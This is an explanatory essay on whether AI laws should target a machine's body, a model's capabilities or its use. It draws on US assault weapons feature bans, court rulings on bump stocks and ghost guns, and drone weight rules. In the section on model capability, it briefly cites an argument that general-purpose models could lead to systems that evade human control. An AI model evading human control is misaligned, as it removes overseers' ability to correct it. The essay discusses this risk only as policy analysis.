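# Should AI rules target the machine's body, the model's capabilities, or the use?

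## Three things an AI rule can attach to

A law on artificial intelligence has to specify what it applies to. It might name a kind of machine, such as a humanoid robot or a drone. It might name a property of the software, such as how capable it is or how much computing power was used to train it. Or it might name an activity, such as hiring, regardless of the technology people use for it. A rule's regulatory target is the thing that makes the rule apply. The target determines which products a law covers, who has to comply, and how easily a company can avoid the law by changing its product.

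Take a humanoid robot that works in a care home. It fetches drinks, helps residents out of their chairs and reminds them to take their medicine. Its speech and its choice of what to do next come from a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to hold a conversation and plan simple tasks. A legislature that worries about this robot could regulate its body, for instance by requiring a safety certificate for every humanoid above a certain weight. It could regulate the model, by making the developer test it for dangerous abilities before release. Or it could regulate the job, by requiring a nurse to check any automated advice about medicine. (Some laws attach to the company that develops the model instead.)

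Each of these laws would stop applying after a different change. If the manufacturer replaces the legs with wheels, the robot may no longer count as a humanoid. If the manufacturer swaps in a less capable model, the testing duty may no longer apply, even though the robot weighs the same. If the care home moves the robot to the reception desk, the medicine rule no longer applies, which is presumably what the legislature would want.

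### Model, system and machine

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A system is what a company builds around the model, including the instructions, interface, filters and links to other software. *Regulating High-Risk Technologies* (Yusoff, 2025) describes AI systems as machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions and content. This description does not require a robotic body. The machine is the physical object that carries the system. The same model can run in a chatbot, a call centre and a robot at once, and an overnight update can give a robot a different model.

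The European Union's AI Act distinguishes models from systems. To count as general-purpose, a model must be able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, however its developer puts it on the market. Most foundation models, the large models on which other companies build their products, fall into this category, according to RAND's *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk*. Aspen Digital explains that a system built on such a model may be subject to further duties that depend on the system's purpose. The Act could therefore cover the care robot both for its model and for the job it does, with different companies responsible for each.

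### Why laws use proxies

A legislature could ban the harm itself, for example by forbidding anyone to run a robot that endangers residents. But manufacturers would not know from such a law what to build, or inspectors what to look for. So laws often use a proxy, something easy to check in place of the danger. A minimum drinking age is a proxy for maturity, and it works because a barman can check a date of birth.

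Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, illustrates the trade-off between clarity and fit with an old classroom example, a rule against vehicles in a park. If the purpose is quiet, a ban on disturbing noise would fit it much better, but visitors and wardens would have to argue about how loud is too loud. Lawmakers accept a looser fit in exchange for a rule that people can understand from its text and apply without expertise. Sometimes a divided legislature can also pass nothing but a compromise. Bennett Moses thinks it virtually impossible to write a rule that is both perfectly clear and perfectly aimed.

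A rule is overbroad when it covers things that do not pose the harm, as when the park's vehicle ban keeps out a silent electric cart. It has a gap when it misses things that do pose the harm, such as a noisy crowd on the lawn. Lawyers call these rules over-inclusive and under-inclusive. New inventions make both problems worse. Bennett Moses imagines silent "bubble cars" that bounce harmlessly off whatever they hit, which the ban would cover, and hover cars that roar above the park without driving through it, which the ban might not cover.

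A design-around is a deliberate, lawful change to a product that takes it outside a rule while keeping what made it useful. For example, a shop barred from handing out thin plastic bags might hand out slightly thicker ones. The inventor of a hover car, by contrast, may not have been thinking of the park. Bennett Moses contrasts the builders of railways, who unsettled the law without trying to, with tax lawyers, who rearrange a client's affairs so that a tax provision no longer covers them.

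*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) describes how seed producers avoided European legislation on genetically modified crops. The legislation targeted crops altered with one technique, recombinant DNA. Seed producers instead used chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations, to obtain commercially desirable traits. The resulting crops may be as risky as the ones the law targeted, or riskier. The legal scholar Dan Burk calls such products "perverse innovations".

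### The machine's body

Calo (2015), in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, argues for treating robots as a legal subject of their own. He defines a robot as an artificial object or system that senses its surroundings, processes what it senses and acts on the world. A laptop with a camera doesn't qualify because it does not act on the world in this sense, nor does a remote-controlled car, because its driver does the processing.

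Calo argues that robots are distinctive partly because they combine software with the ability to injure people. American courts limited liability for faulty software early on, and hardly anyone would think of suing Microsoft because Word lost a manuscript. That tolerance is much harder to defend when the faulty software controls a robot lifting an old man out of a chair. Calo adds that people respond to robots almost as if they were alive, so strongly that soldiers have sometimes put themselves in danger to save military robots. In a care home, this response could matter as much as the robot's physical strength.

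There are also practical arguments for regulating the body. An inspector can weigh a robot, measure the force of its grip and count how many a care home owns. Customs officers can hold it at a port. Developers can trivially move a model from country to country, as Wang and colleagues note, and anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so there is no shipment to stop. A robot's weight and motor strength also limit how hard it can hit someone, whatever software it runs.

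Below that ceiling, an official can learn little from the body about how a robot will behave. Calo himself points out that two physically identical robots can behave very differently because of small differences in their software. An official who has measured every part of the care robot still does not know whether it will let go of a resident's arm when she asks.

Jack Balkin, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, raised a deeper objection to Calo's search for the "essential qualities" of robots. *The Path of Robotics Law* (Balkin, 2015) argues that it is unhelpful to treat any feature of a technology as essential apart from how people use it, because the use keeps changing. Thirty years earlier, Balkin writes, people might have said that making calls away from home was essential to a mobile phone. By 2015, people mainly used their phones for other things.

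Balkin takes the same view of physical injury. Ordinary objects such as toasters also have bodies, and a dropped laptop can break a toe. Programmed machines are new in that they interact with their surroundings, and the resulting harm may be physical, emotional or financial. Automated trading, for example, can destabilise a securities market without any physical contact. He also expects the boundary between robots and AI agents without bodies to blur. His example is a robotic cat that an elderly owner can stroke and look after, which has both physical and emotional effects.

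The strength of this objection to body-based law depends on the harm. If the care robot drops a resident, the injury could not have happened without the body. But if it talks her out of taking her heart pills, a tablet computer running the same model could have done that too, and a law on humanoids would not cover the tablet.

Neither scholar gives much support to rules based on a machine's shape. Calo's definition covers driverless cars as well as humanoids, and he thinks it would be somewhat arbitrary to deny that a projected figure acts on the world if it has sensors, speakers and a line of credit for ordering takeaway food. He wanted to define a field of law and study, which is far broader than the scope of a statute on two-legged machines.

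### The model's capability

The model inside a robot may also run in thousands of other products, which is the basis of the argument for regulating the model itself. Center for AI Policy's *Broadening AI Regulation Beyond Use Case* (2024) responds to companies such as NVIDIA and IBM, which had suggested leaving airline AI to airline regulators, medical AI to medical regulators, and so on. The Center argues that this division made sense when each AI program did one narrow job. It argues that the division works badly for general-purpose models such as GPT-4, because they can be misused in many fields at once, are improving very rapidly, and could lead to systems that evade human control. The Center proposes a central regulator that would sort models into tiers by indicators of capability and place heavier duties on the higher tiers.

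In the care-home example, part of the argument for a central regulator is that it would avoid duplicated work. Without one, inspectors of care homes, hospitals and schools would each have to discover the same flaw in the same model, and perhaps none of them would have power over the company able to fix it. Wang and colleagues, who mostly favour rules on use, accept that the few developers at the top of the supply chain have immense market power and keep control of the core components.

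Some dangers also fall outside any regulated trade. A person who asks a chatbot for help making a pathogen has no licence that an inspector could withdraw, and a penalty after an outbreak comes too late to prevent the harm.

While European legislators were drafting the AI Act, two researchers behind a policy brief made a related request. In Tech Policy Press' *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk*, Myers West of the AI Now Institute and Khan of Yale asked for a broad category that would outlast the excitement over chatbots, and Khan stressed the need to look beyond the application layer (the finished products). The final Act does impose duties on model developers. Article 55(1)(c), for example, requires providers of frontier models to track serious incidents and report them to the authorities, but Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If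 We're Lucky* finds the scope of that duty legally uncertain because it depends on one definition.

Regulators have difficulty evaluating a general-purpose model at the source, before a company adapts it. A program that predicts which borrowers will default has one task, so an evaluator can compare its predictions with what happened. A general-purpose model has no single task, and Wang and colleagues argue that its score on a set of test questions often has only a tenuous link to its performance after a company has adapted and deployed it.

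The features common to all uses of a model tend to be technical, such as its size or the amount of computation used to train it. These figures appeal to regulators because they are easy to define and measure, but they are still proxies. A computation threshold could cover a harmless climate model and miss a program that needs little computation but spreads misinformation. Wang and colleagues expect such rules to be broad in scope but shallow in substance.

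That criticism applies more to measures of size and computation than to direct tests of ability. If the fear is that a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, a test of that ability measures something close to the harm, and the result matters for every product that contains the model. Such tests are less useful for the care robot. If its model scores high on medical questions, an inspector still learns little about how the robot will treat a confused resident.

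### The job

One reason to regulate use is that the same object can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. In *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, Frazier and Reddie (2025) compare experienced drivers taking large Ford pickups down a narrow street at 10 miles an hour with inexperienced teenagers driving small Fiats at 90. The Fiats pose more risk despite having less power, and the same speed limit applies to both vehicles. Similarly, a modest AI system in a sensitive setting may do more damage than a very large model that stays in the laboratory.

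The analogy is weaker than it seems. Road law governs driving, but it also sets standards for brakes and lights, and many countries require a special licence for heavy lorries. Frazier and Reddie themselves would keep computation as a trigger for closer scrutiny. Their main remedy, disclosure about training data, would have developers provide information about their models, so it too covers a stage before use.

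Bennett Moses, who has written for years about the trouble with "technology" as a regulatory target, makes a stronger argument. In UNSW Allens Hub's *Supporting Responsible AI* (2023), a submission to the Australian government, she and four colleagues argue that defining and regulating a technology is useful only where the problem is specific to that technology. The problems associated with AI seldom are. Robodebt, the Australian scheme that sent inaccurate debt notices to welfare recipients, ran on explicit programming, which falls outside the definition of AI the government was then considering. Organisations have also made discriminatory decisions using traditional statistics or stereotypes. Bennett Moses and her colleagues would rather update privacy, consumer and discrimination law so that it works whatever tool people use.

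They do allow exceptions. When Australia prohibited human cloning, it banned particular cloning techniques. A ban on the existence of clones would have covered identical twins, and the ethical concern was about the techniques. They see the same match between problem and technology in two uses of AI, biometric mass identification and weapons that make the decision to kill.

Technology-specific rules can quickly become outdated, which is why Australia's Productivity Commission advises regulating outcomes where possible, but rules on conduct become outdated too. An example from Bennett Moses's work is the Americans with Disabilities Act, which forbids employers to discriminate on grounds of disability, whatever method they use to find out about it. Then genetic tests made it possible to learn that a healthy applicant might fall ill decades later. The Supreme Court had read "disability" as a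 present limitation, so an applicant rejected over such a test probably had no remedy. Congress passed a separate law on genetic discrimination in 2008. Bennett Moses concludes that technology-neutral drafting is not enough, and that courts, agencies and law reform bodies have to keep adjusting the rules.

A rule can even stop serving its purpose while its wording stays accurate. *Technological "Disruption" of the Law's Imagined Scene* (Kaminski, 2023) takes up Balkin and Reva Siegel's idea that lawmakers write with a typical situation in mind. When people begin to use a technology differently, the situation changes and the balance that the lawmakers struck can fail. If drafters required a nurse to supervise the care robot and pictured her in the room, the requirement would accomplish much less if she were watching twenty robots on a screen.

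Rules on use also need somebody to observe the use. A regulator can monitor a handful of developers, but there are thousands of care homes, and a robot with a general-purpose model can go from carrying trays to giving medical advice within one conversation. It may be hard to say who is responsible, too. Wang and colleagues point out that once one company has trained a model further on its own data and another has built it into a product, courts cannot cleanly separate the layers of work to find out whose caused the harm.

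They still treat regulating use as the default. They think a law should target technical properties only if a technology-neutral rule would be demonstrably impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the harms. They cite nuclear safety as a field where neutral rules are inadequate, because the damage from a meltdown is too lasting for lawmakers to wait and see.

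### Questions to ask of any rule

These arguments are general, and a particular law can do better or worse than its type. Six questions help to tell which:

- Does the target fit the harm? A weight limit has something to do with crushing injuries and nothing to do with bad advice.
- How easily can a company escape the rule, and what does it give up by doing so? Wheels instead of legs are a real loss in a building with stairs. In a bungalow they cost almost nothing.
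- What harmless things does the rule cover? A law on humanoids written for care homes might also apply to a museum guide.
- How long will the rule stay accurate, both in its wording and in the situation it assumes?
- Can an official check whether the rule applies, and with what? A set of scales will do for weight. Tests of ability take a laboratory and experts, and a rule on use may require access to a resident's bedroom.
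- At what moment does the rule take effect?

Rules on the three targets can take effect at different times. A rule on the body can apply at the border or the point of sale, and a rule on capability can apply before the developer releases the model. A rule on use often can't apply until the machine is at work, although the care home could be required to get a licence earlier.

Opinions differ on how early the law should act. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues for restraint because forecasts about technology are unreliable and early statutes have hidden drawbacks, including biased enforcement and regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to steer its own regulator. Wang and colleagues would accept early intervention where the damage might be catastrophic or irreversible, because later remedies may be inadequate. Waiting for the first few accidents is defensible for a robot that might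 spill tea, but much harder to defend for a model that might help someone make a pathogen.

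## Firearms laws that ban features

American legislatures have banned guns by their physical features for more than thirty years, and researchers have tracked how manufacturers, buyers and criminals responded. Laws on robot bodies are too new to have a comparable record. The gun laws are also instructive because they cover both features that hardly change what a weapon can do and one feature, magazine size, that may change it considerably.

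The laws concern semiautomatic firearms, which fire one bullet for each squeeze of the trigger and then load the next automatically. Machine guns, which keep firing while the shooter holds the trigger down, have required a federal permit to own since 1934. Many ordinary pistols and hunting rifles are semiautomatic, so legislators who wanted to ban only "assault weapons" had to find a way to distinguish them from other semiautomatics.

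### The federal ban of 1994

In January 1989 a man with a civilian version of the AK-47 opened fire on a schoolyard in Stockton, California, killing five children and wounding 29 other people. California banned assault weapons that year. The shooting also prompted a ban in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago (News From The States, *US Supreme Court to weigh bans on AR-15s, similar guns*, 2026). Congress followed on 13 September 1994 with a national ban that would expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it.

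The most detailed account of that law comes from an evaluation for the US Justice Department led by the criminologist Christopher Koper. As Koper, Woods and Roth (2004), in *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban*, explain, Congress banned 18 models and variations by name, including the Colt AR-15, the AK series, the Uzi and the TEC-9 pistol, together with exact copies by any manufacturer. For guns not on the list, Congress wrote a test based on features. A semiautomatic rifle that could take a detachable magazine (the removable container that feeds cartridges into the gun) was an assault weapon if it had at least two of the following:

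- a folding or telescoping stock
- a pistol grip that protrudes beneath the firing action
- a bayonet mount
- a flash hider, or a threaded barrel designed to take one
- a grenade launcher

Pistols and shotguns had their own lists, and the pistol list included an unloaded weight of more than 50 ounces. By the end of 1997, the federal firearms bureau, ATF, had identified 118 models and variations that met the law's criteria.

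Congress also banned most magazines holding more than ten rounds. This ban affected far more of the market, because about 40 percent of semiautomatic handgun models and most semiautomatic rifle models came with larger magazines or had a version that did.

Weapons and magazines made before the law took effect remained legal to own and sell. Americans then had more than 1.5 million assault weapons and nearly 25 million guns equipped with large magazines, and importers brought in another 4.7 million magazines made before the ban between 1995 and 2000. Congress also exempted several hundred hunting and sporting guns by name. One was the Ruger Mini-14, a semiautomatic rifle that can take large magazines made for military rifles. The exemption covered the Mini-14 with an ordinary stock but not with a folding one.

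### How the AR-15 became the Match Target

The Colt AR-15 is a civilian rifle patterned after the US military's M-16. The ban listed it by name, and its pistol grip, bayonet mount and threaded barrel with a flash hider would also have made it illegal under the feature test. Colt removed the bayonet mount, flash hider and threading, and sold the modified rifle as the Match Target H-Bar. It was legal because the ban allowed one listed feature, and only the pistol grip remained.

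Koper and colleagues describe the new rifle as otherwise essentially identical to the old one. It could also use the 30-round magazines made for the AR-15 and the M-16, which were still on sale under the exemption. The ten-round limit applied only to newly made magazines.

Buyers lost very little from this design-around. Few people at a rifle range need a bayonet or a flash hider, which makes a shooter harder to see at night. American production of AR-15-type rifles did fall by 51 percent between 1993–94 and 1996–97, but largely because the market was already full. Distributors' advertised prices had jumped by at least 50 percent while Congress debated the ban, and manufacturers had rushed to build guns that the law would exempt. Production then rose 156 percent by 1999–2000, and manufacturers made more of these rifles in 1999 than in 1994. The Violence Policy Center (2004), a group campaigning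 for a stricter ban, counted more than 40 gunmakers selling "post-ban" versions of assault weapons and estimated that the total number of these guns had passed a million.

Pistol makers had less success with the same approach. Intratec removed the threaded barrel and barrel shroud from its TEC-9 and called the new pistol the AB-10, for "after ban", but went out of business after 1999. Production of assault pistols and their legal substitutes fell by 80 percent, while production of AR-15-type rifles fell by half. Total handgun production was down 47 percent at the time, so the ban probably explains only part of the drop in assault pistols. Koper and colleagues suggest that assault pistol buyers cared more about the military features than rifle owners did.

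Importers had already shown how the rifle market would react. In 1989 ATF barred foreign semiautomatic rifles that had any of several military features. Imports of rifles that lacked those features but could still take large military magazines rose from 19,147 in 1991 to 191,341 in 1993. The Clinton administration stopped this trade in 1998 by barring imports of any semiautomatic rifle that could take such a magazine, which removed 58 more models from the import market. The new criterion was much harder to design around because manufacturers could meet it only by giving up a capability that many buyers wanted. Chip designers later faced a similar change in export controls.

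### California's successive definitions

California has spent longer than Congress trying to write a feature rule that manufacturers cannot avoid. Its 1989 law listed dozens of guns by make and model. Such a list is easy to apply, but manufacturers could sell nearly the same rifle under a name not on it.

From January 2000, the state also had a general definition of an assault weapon, which included any semiautomatic centre-fire rifle that could take a detachable magazine and had at least one of six features: a protruding pistol grip, a thumbhole stock, a folding or telescoping stock, a flash suppressor, a forward pistol grip, or a grenade or flare launcher. Centre-fire cartridges are used in nearly all but the smallest calibres. The definition covered renamed copies, as well as rifles like the Match Target, whose pistol grip was enough to make it illegal. The same legislation banned the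 sale of new magazines holding more than ten rounds.

Manufacturers then designed around the definition of "detachable". State regulations defined a detachable magazine as one that a person could remove without taking apart the gun's action or using a tool, and they counted a bullet as a tool. Manufacturers replaced the usual magazine release with a small recessed button that a finger could not reach but the tip of a bullet could. This "bullet button" made the magazine legally non-detachable, so the rifle could keep its pistol grip, folding stock and flash suppressor, even though a practised shooter could still change magazines in seconds.

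In December 2015 two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, using rifles originally sold with bullet buttons. The legislature amended the definition in 2016. From January 2017, any centre-fire semiautomatic rifle with one of the listed features needed a "fixed" magazine, meaning one that could not be removed without taking the action apart. Owners could keep their bullet-button rifles if they registered them with the state.

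Two kinds of rifle replaced the bullet-button models. Some manufacturers and owners kept the pistol grip and fitted a lock that released the magazine only when the shooter partly opened the rifle. Others made the rifle "featureless" by replacing the pistol grip with a fin that stops the thumb from wrapping round it, fixing the stock in one position and removing the flash suppressor. With no listed feature, the rifle could have an ordinary magazine release again. A featureless rifle is more awkward to hold than a bullet-button rifle but quicker to reload, even though the amendment was meant to slow reloading.

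Each amendment worked as its drafters intended for the product it targeted. But throughout, Californians could buy a semiautomatic rifle that fired the same cartridge as an AR-15, as fast as the shooter could pull the trigger. From 2000, the limit on new magazines applied to all of these rifles, whatever their grip.

### Gun crime under the federal ban

Koper and colleagues studied the federal ban's effect on crime by comparing guns that police recovered before and after 1994, using records from six cities and national data reported to ATF. They also tracked prices, production and the share of gun crimes that ended in death. Police records often did not distinguish an original assault weapon from its legal successor, so the comparison is rough, particularly for rifles.

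The share of gun crimes involving assault weapons fell in every city, by between 17 and 72 percent. Most of the decline came from assault pistols. The share involving assault rifles did not clearly decline, partly because such crimes were already rare and partly because people could substitute rifles like the Match Target.

This decline could not have had much effect on overall violence. Before the ban, most studies found assault weapons in about 2 percent of gun crimes, and no estimate exceeded 8 percent. Criminals used guns with large magazines much more often, in 14 to 26 percent of gun crimes. In the four cities with usable data, that share held steady or rose until at least the late 1990s. Koper and colleagues attribute this to the immense supply of magazines exempted from the ban.

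Gun homicides fell by about 38 percent between 1994 and 1999, but the researchers did not credit the ban, because crimes with large magazines had not fallen. The share of violent gun crimes that ended in death had not fallen either. It was about 2.9 percent in 1992–93 and 2.94 percent in 2001–02. The researchers also thought it was too early for a final verdict, because the exemptions meant any benefit would come slowly.

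Koper and colleagues' best evidence on magazine size came from handgun attacks in Jersey City. Attackers fired more than ten shots in about 3 percent of the incidents, and those incidents accounted for nearly 5 percent of the people shot. The researchers so considered a 5 percent cut in shootings a reasonable upper bound on what the ban might ever achieve, and expected the real effect to be smaller. Even a 1 percent cut would have meant 588 fewer people shot in 2000.

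### Features and magazine capacity

Koper and colleagues concluded that the banned features, such as bayonet mounts, had little to do with how the weapons operate. They called the large magazine "arguably the most functionally important feature" of most assault weapons. A shooter with a 30-round magazine can fire 30 times without reloading, while one with a ten-round magazine has to stop twice to fire the same number. Each pause gives people a chance to run or to tackle the shooter.

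The case for banning some of the other features is stronger. Supporters of the ban argued that a pistol grip on a rifle, or a shroud that protects the hand from a hot barrel, helps a shooter keep control during rapid fire, and that a folding stock makes a rifle easier to hide. Opponents replied that these features were largely cosmetic and that the guns worked like any other semiautomatic, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiautomatic Assault Weapons Ban*. As of 2004, no study had measured whether grips or flash hiders changed the outcome of attacks, and Koper and colleagues listed the question for future research.

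Later research has mostly distinguished between the two provisions in the same way, although the evidence is thin. The research organisation RAND (2026) reviewed 207 studies of 18 types of gun policy for the fifth and last scheduled edition of its *Science of Gun Policy*. According to the passage quoted by NRA-ILA (2026), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, RAND found the evidence inconclusive on whether banning either assault weapons or large magazines affects total homicides. An inconclusive rating means the studies are too weak or contradictory to settle the question, so a small effect remains possible.

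The evidence on mass shootings is somewhat more favorable to magazine limits. In *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023), RAND raised its rating to "limited evidence" that bans on high-capacity magazines may reduce mass shootings and the deaths they cause. That rating is well below "supportive", the highest on RAND's scale.

In *The Effect of Large-Capacity Magazine Bans on High-Fatality Mass Shootings, 1990–2017*, one of the studies behind such findings, Klarevas, Conner and Hemenway (2019) compared states with and without magazine bans over 28 years, controlling for ten other variables. They looked at the 69 shootings in which at least six people died. States without a ban had these shootings at more than twice the rate of states with one, and shooters who used large magazines killed 62 percent more people on average. With only 69 events, a few shootings in different places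 could shift the estimates noticeably. Shooters who set out to kill many people may also choose large magazines for that reason, so the higher toll may partly reflect their intention.

Rocque, Duwe and Siegel (2021) studied large-magazine bans and assault weapon bans separately, using data on 156 mass public shootings. Large-magazine bans showed promise in reducing the number of victims, and permit requirements in reducing the number of shootings. Assault weapon bans did not appear to affect how often such shootings happened.

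The most favourable estimate for the 1994 law comes from Alexander Lundberg of Northwestern University and colleagues, who used linear regression to estimate its effect on public mass shootings from 1966 to 2022. The campaign group Everytown cites their figure of 38 shootings that the law could have prevented between 2005 and 2022 if Congress had kept it in force. This figure depends on how the trend would have continued over those 18 years with the law in force, which nobody observed. The features test and the magazine limit also began and ended on the same days, so a national trend cannot show which of them was responsible for any effect.

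A ban on assault rifles fits the fear of mass shootings better than it fits gun murder in general. Assault weapons were present in roughly 30 percent of fatal public mass shootings between 1966 and 2023, according to figures cited in *Supreme Court asks* (Bragg, 2026). In 2024, rifles of every kind were involved in 3 percent of gun murders and non-negligent manslaughters, and handguns in 53 percent.

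### The case that Congress wrote the ban badly

Supporters of assault weapons bans blame the 1994 law's weak results on its drafting. When the ban expired, the Violence Policy Center said that simply renewing it "would have done little" to stop the flow of slightly altered guns. The law's history supports much of this explanation. Koper and colleagues recount that an earlier draft covered "substantial substitutes" for the named guns as well as exact copies, and required owners to register later sales of exempted weapons. Legislators dropped both provisions to win votes. They also shortened the list of banned models and added a long list of exempt ones.

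The argument is strongest for magazines. Tens of millions of large magazines were legally in circulation, so the evaluation could not really test what would happen if criminals had trouble getting them. A law with the exemption needed more than ten years to produce a measurable effect. Without the exemption, a law might have produced one within a few years, but Congress would have had to buy back or confiscate property that people had bought lawfully.

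The argument is weaker for features, because California closed the gaps that Congress left open and manufacturers still found a compliant rifle. A ban on substantial substitutes might work better, since it would cover a modified rifle however the manufacturer had altered it, but dealers and buyers would then have to judge how similar is too similar. Massachusetts tried something close to this with an enforcement notice that outlawed copies or duplicates of rifles such as the AR-15. *Many Firearm Buyers and Sellers do not Comply with Assault Weapons Bans* (Clark, 2022) reports that much of the market ignored the rules, and cites University of California San Diego research suggesting that compliance would improve if the authorities enforced them.

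Anyone drafting a law on robot bodies will face the same choice. A list of banned parts, such as legs or hands, would encourage manufacturers to leave one off to avoid the ban. Like the limit on magazine capacity, a limit on the force a robot can exert would be harder to avoid without making the robot less useful.

### How courts read technical definitions

Drafters also have to consider how judges will apply a statute's words to unforeseen inventions. The Supreme Court decided two such cases about guns in less than a year, with opposite results.

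*Garland v. Cargill* (2024) was about bump stocks, which replace the part of a semiautomatic rifle that rests against the shoulder and let the rest of the rifle slide back and forth. After each shot, the recoil pushes the rifle backwards, away from the shooter's finger. The shooter keeps pushing the barrel forward with the other hand, so the trigger bumps into the stationary finger and the rifle fires again. A rifle can fire hundreds of rounds a minute this way. In 2017 a gunman with bump stocks killed about 60 people at a concert in Las Vegas, and ATF then classed the devices as machine guns, reversing its earlier position.

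The 1934 statute defines a machine gun as a weapon that fires more than one shot automatically "by a single function of the trigger". The Court held, by six votes to three, that a rifle with a bump stock does not meet this definition. Justice Thomas, writing for the majority, reasoned that each shot is a separate function of the trigger because the trigger has to reset and release the hammer again for every bullet. He added that the firing was not automatic either, because the shooter had to keep up forward pressure on the rifle. Justice Sotomayor, in dissent, interpreted the phrase by what the shooter does, which is to pull the trigger once and keep pushing forward while the rifle continues to fire. Justice Alito agreed with the majority on the text but noted that Congress could amend the law.

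The 1934 law used trigger movement as a proxy for rate of fire. This was a good proxy until someone found a way to fire nearly as fast with a different movement. The Court still applied the proxy, even though it recognised that the resulting weapon could be almost as deadly as a machine gun.

The manufacturers lost in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). Some companies sold kits of gun parts that a buyer could finish at home. They did not treat the kits as firearms, so they sold them without serial numbers or background checks. Police sent about 1,600 such "ghost guns" to the federal government for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. In 2022 ATF issued a rule applying the Gun Control Act of 1968 to some of the kits. The Act defines a firearm to include any weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire a projectile.

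The Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two. Justice Gorsuch pointed to a kit that an ordinary person could turn into a working pistol in about twenty minutes with common tools. He reasoned that people often call an unfinished object by the name of the finished one, as when someone says they bought a table that still needs to be assembled. The challengers attacked the whole rule rather than its application to a particular product, so it was enough that some kits clearly qualified. The Court did not decide harder cases, such as kits that take many hours of skilled work.

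The two results differ largely because of the wording. Congress's 1968 definition included the possibility of conversion, so selling a gun in pieces did not take it outside the law. The 1934 definition depended on one mechanical event, and a device that avoided that event fell outside it. A legislature that wants to cover robots that owners can easily arm, or remote-controlled machines that a software update can make autonomous, would do well to mention conversion explicitly.

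### The bans before the Supreme Court in late 2026

Both cases depended on what Congress had written, and Congress could change the outcome. The assault weapons bans now face a constitutional challenge, which legislators could not overcome by redrafting a definition. On 2 December 2026 the Supreme Court heard arguments on whether the bans in Connecticut and Cook County violate the Second Amendment, which protects the right to keep and bear arms. According to Bragg, eleven states and the District of Columbia ban or restrict assault weapons.

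The challengers argue that the Constitution protects AR-15s because so many Americans own them for lawful purposes such as self-defence. The Court's 2008 decision in *District of Columbia v. Heller*, which protected handguns kept at home, gives this argument some support. Elizabeth Prelogar, defending the bans, answered that the rifles have greater range and "wounding capacity" than semiautomatic handguns. Several justices doubted that popularity alone could decide the matter, and Justice Alito pressed her on how to rank firearms by how dangerous they are.

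The Match Target and its many competitors, designed around the restrictions of the 1990s, kept AR-15-type rifles on sale through the ten years in which Congress was trying to restrict them. This helped make the rifles common enough for the present challenge. If popularity does count, a ban that leaves a close substitute on the market may become harder to defend each year it is in force.

Reporters who heard the same arguments made different predictions. ABC News' *Supreme Court appears likely to strike bans on AR-15 assault-style guns* (2026) predicts that the challengers will win, while CBS News' *Supreme Court appears closely split over constitutionality of AR-15 bans* (2026) describes a closer contest. National Public Radio's *In Supreme Court gun case arguments, no slam dunk for either side* (Totenberg and Hopz, 2026) is also cautious. Bragg reports that four justices have shown sympathy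 for such challenges, and that the outcome probably depends on Justice Barrett and Chief Justice Roberts.

The Court should rule by summer 2027. A narrow decision against the bans could protect AR-15s because they are popular and leave other restrictions in place. A broad decision could set a standard that also invalidates limits on magazine capacity, the part of these laws with the better evidence behind it.

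## Drone rules based on weight and on type of flight

A drone's weight directly affects how badly it injures someone if it falls on them. Since December 2015, the United States has used weight to decide which hobby drones owners must register. Other American rules depend on how high the drone flies, how far it goes from its pilot, and whom it flies over. The European Union's rules combine weight with distance from people.

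### The calculation behind 250 grams

In 2015 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted a register of drones so that investigators could trace one to its owner after an accident. It asked the Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Registration Task Force which drones were safe enough to leave out. The task force's 25 members included the drone maker DJI, Walmart and the Air Line Pilots Association. Its *RTF ARC Recommendations Final Report* (2015) explains how it calculated the answer.

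The members started from a British defence study, which estimated that an object carrying 80 joules of energy has a 30 percent chance of killing a person it hits on the head. They then asked how heavy a drone would have to be to carry 80 joules after falling out of the sky. A falling object speeds up until air resistance balances its weight, and at that speed its energy is

E = m²g ÷ (ρSC)

where m is the mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity, ρ is the density of air, S is the area the object presents to the air and C is its drag coefficient. The task force assumed a drone measuring 10 by 20 centimetres with a drag coefficient of 0.3. The answer is about 250 grams, or 0.55 pounds, falling at 57 miles an hour. Because the mass is squared, a drone of the same size and twice the weight would land with four times the energy.

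The task force then estimated the odds of a death. It assumed that the drone fails once every 100 flight hours over a city with 10,000 people per square mile, a fifth of them outdoors and exposed. On those assumptions, the drone would kill fewer than one person per 20 million flight hours. The members judged this risk acceptable after comparing it with the much higher risk in general aviation, which is mostly private flying.

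The 250-gram limit does not follow from these odds. If every blow to the head were fatal, the same formula would give about one death in 6.4 million hours, a rate still about 300 times lower than the task force's figure for general aviation. The limit also depends heavily on the assumed drag coefficient of 0.3, which suits a fairly streamlined object. Tripling the coefficient would raise the limit to about 425 grams.

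Task force members disagreed about the weight limit. Some thought it would force people to register toys, and others wanted no exemption. Some pointed to countries with cut-offs of one or two kilograms, or to the rarity of fatal air accidents caused by birds weighing four pounds on average. *Defining a Lowest-Risk UAS Category* (2017) stresses that the task force described the limit as part of a negotiated package and did not claim it was rigorous.

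The calculation covered only people on the ground, because there were no good data on drones hitting aircraft. The members also agreed that the FAA should not reuse the figure for operating rules unless safety required it. A second advisory committee nevertheless proposed 250 grams as the limit for the lightest class of drones allowed over people, according to *Micro UAS Aviation Rulemaking Committee Report Released*. The FAA adopted that limit in 2021.

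### What changes at the line

An American who flies for fun has to register with the FAA if the drone weighs more than 0.55 pounds. The drone must also have Remote ID, which uses Wi-Fi or Bluetooth to broadcast the drone's identity and position, along with the position of its operator or launch point. Owners of older drones can attach a broadcast module. Without one, they may fly only at designated sites, many of which are model aircraft fields. The FAA has fully enforced these rules since March 2024.

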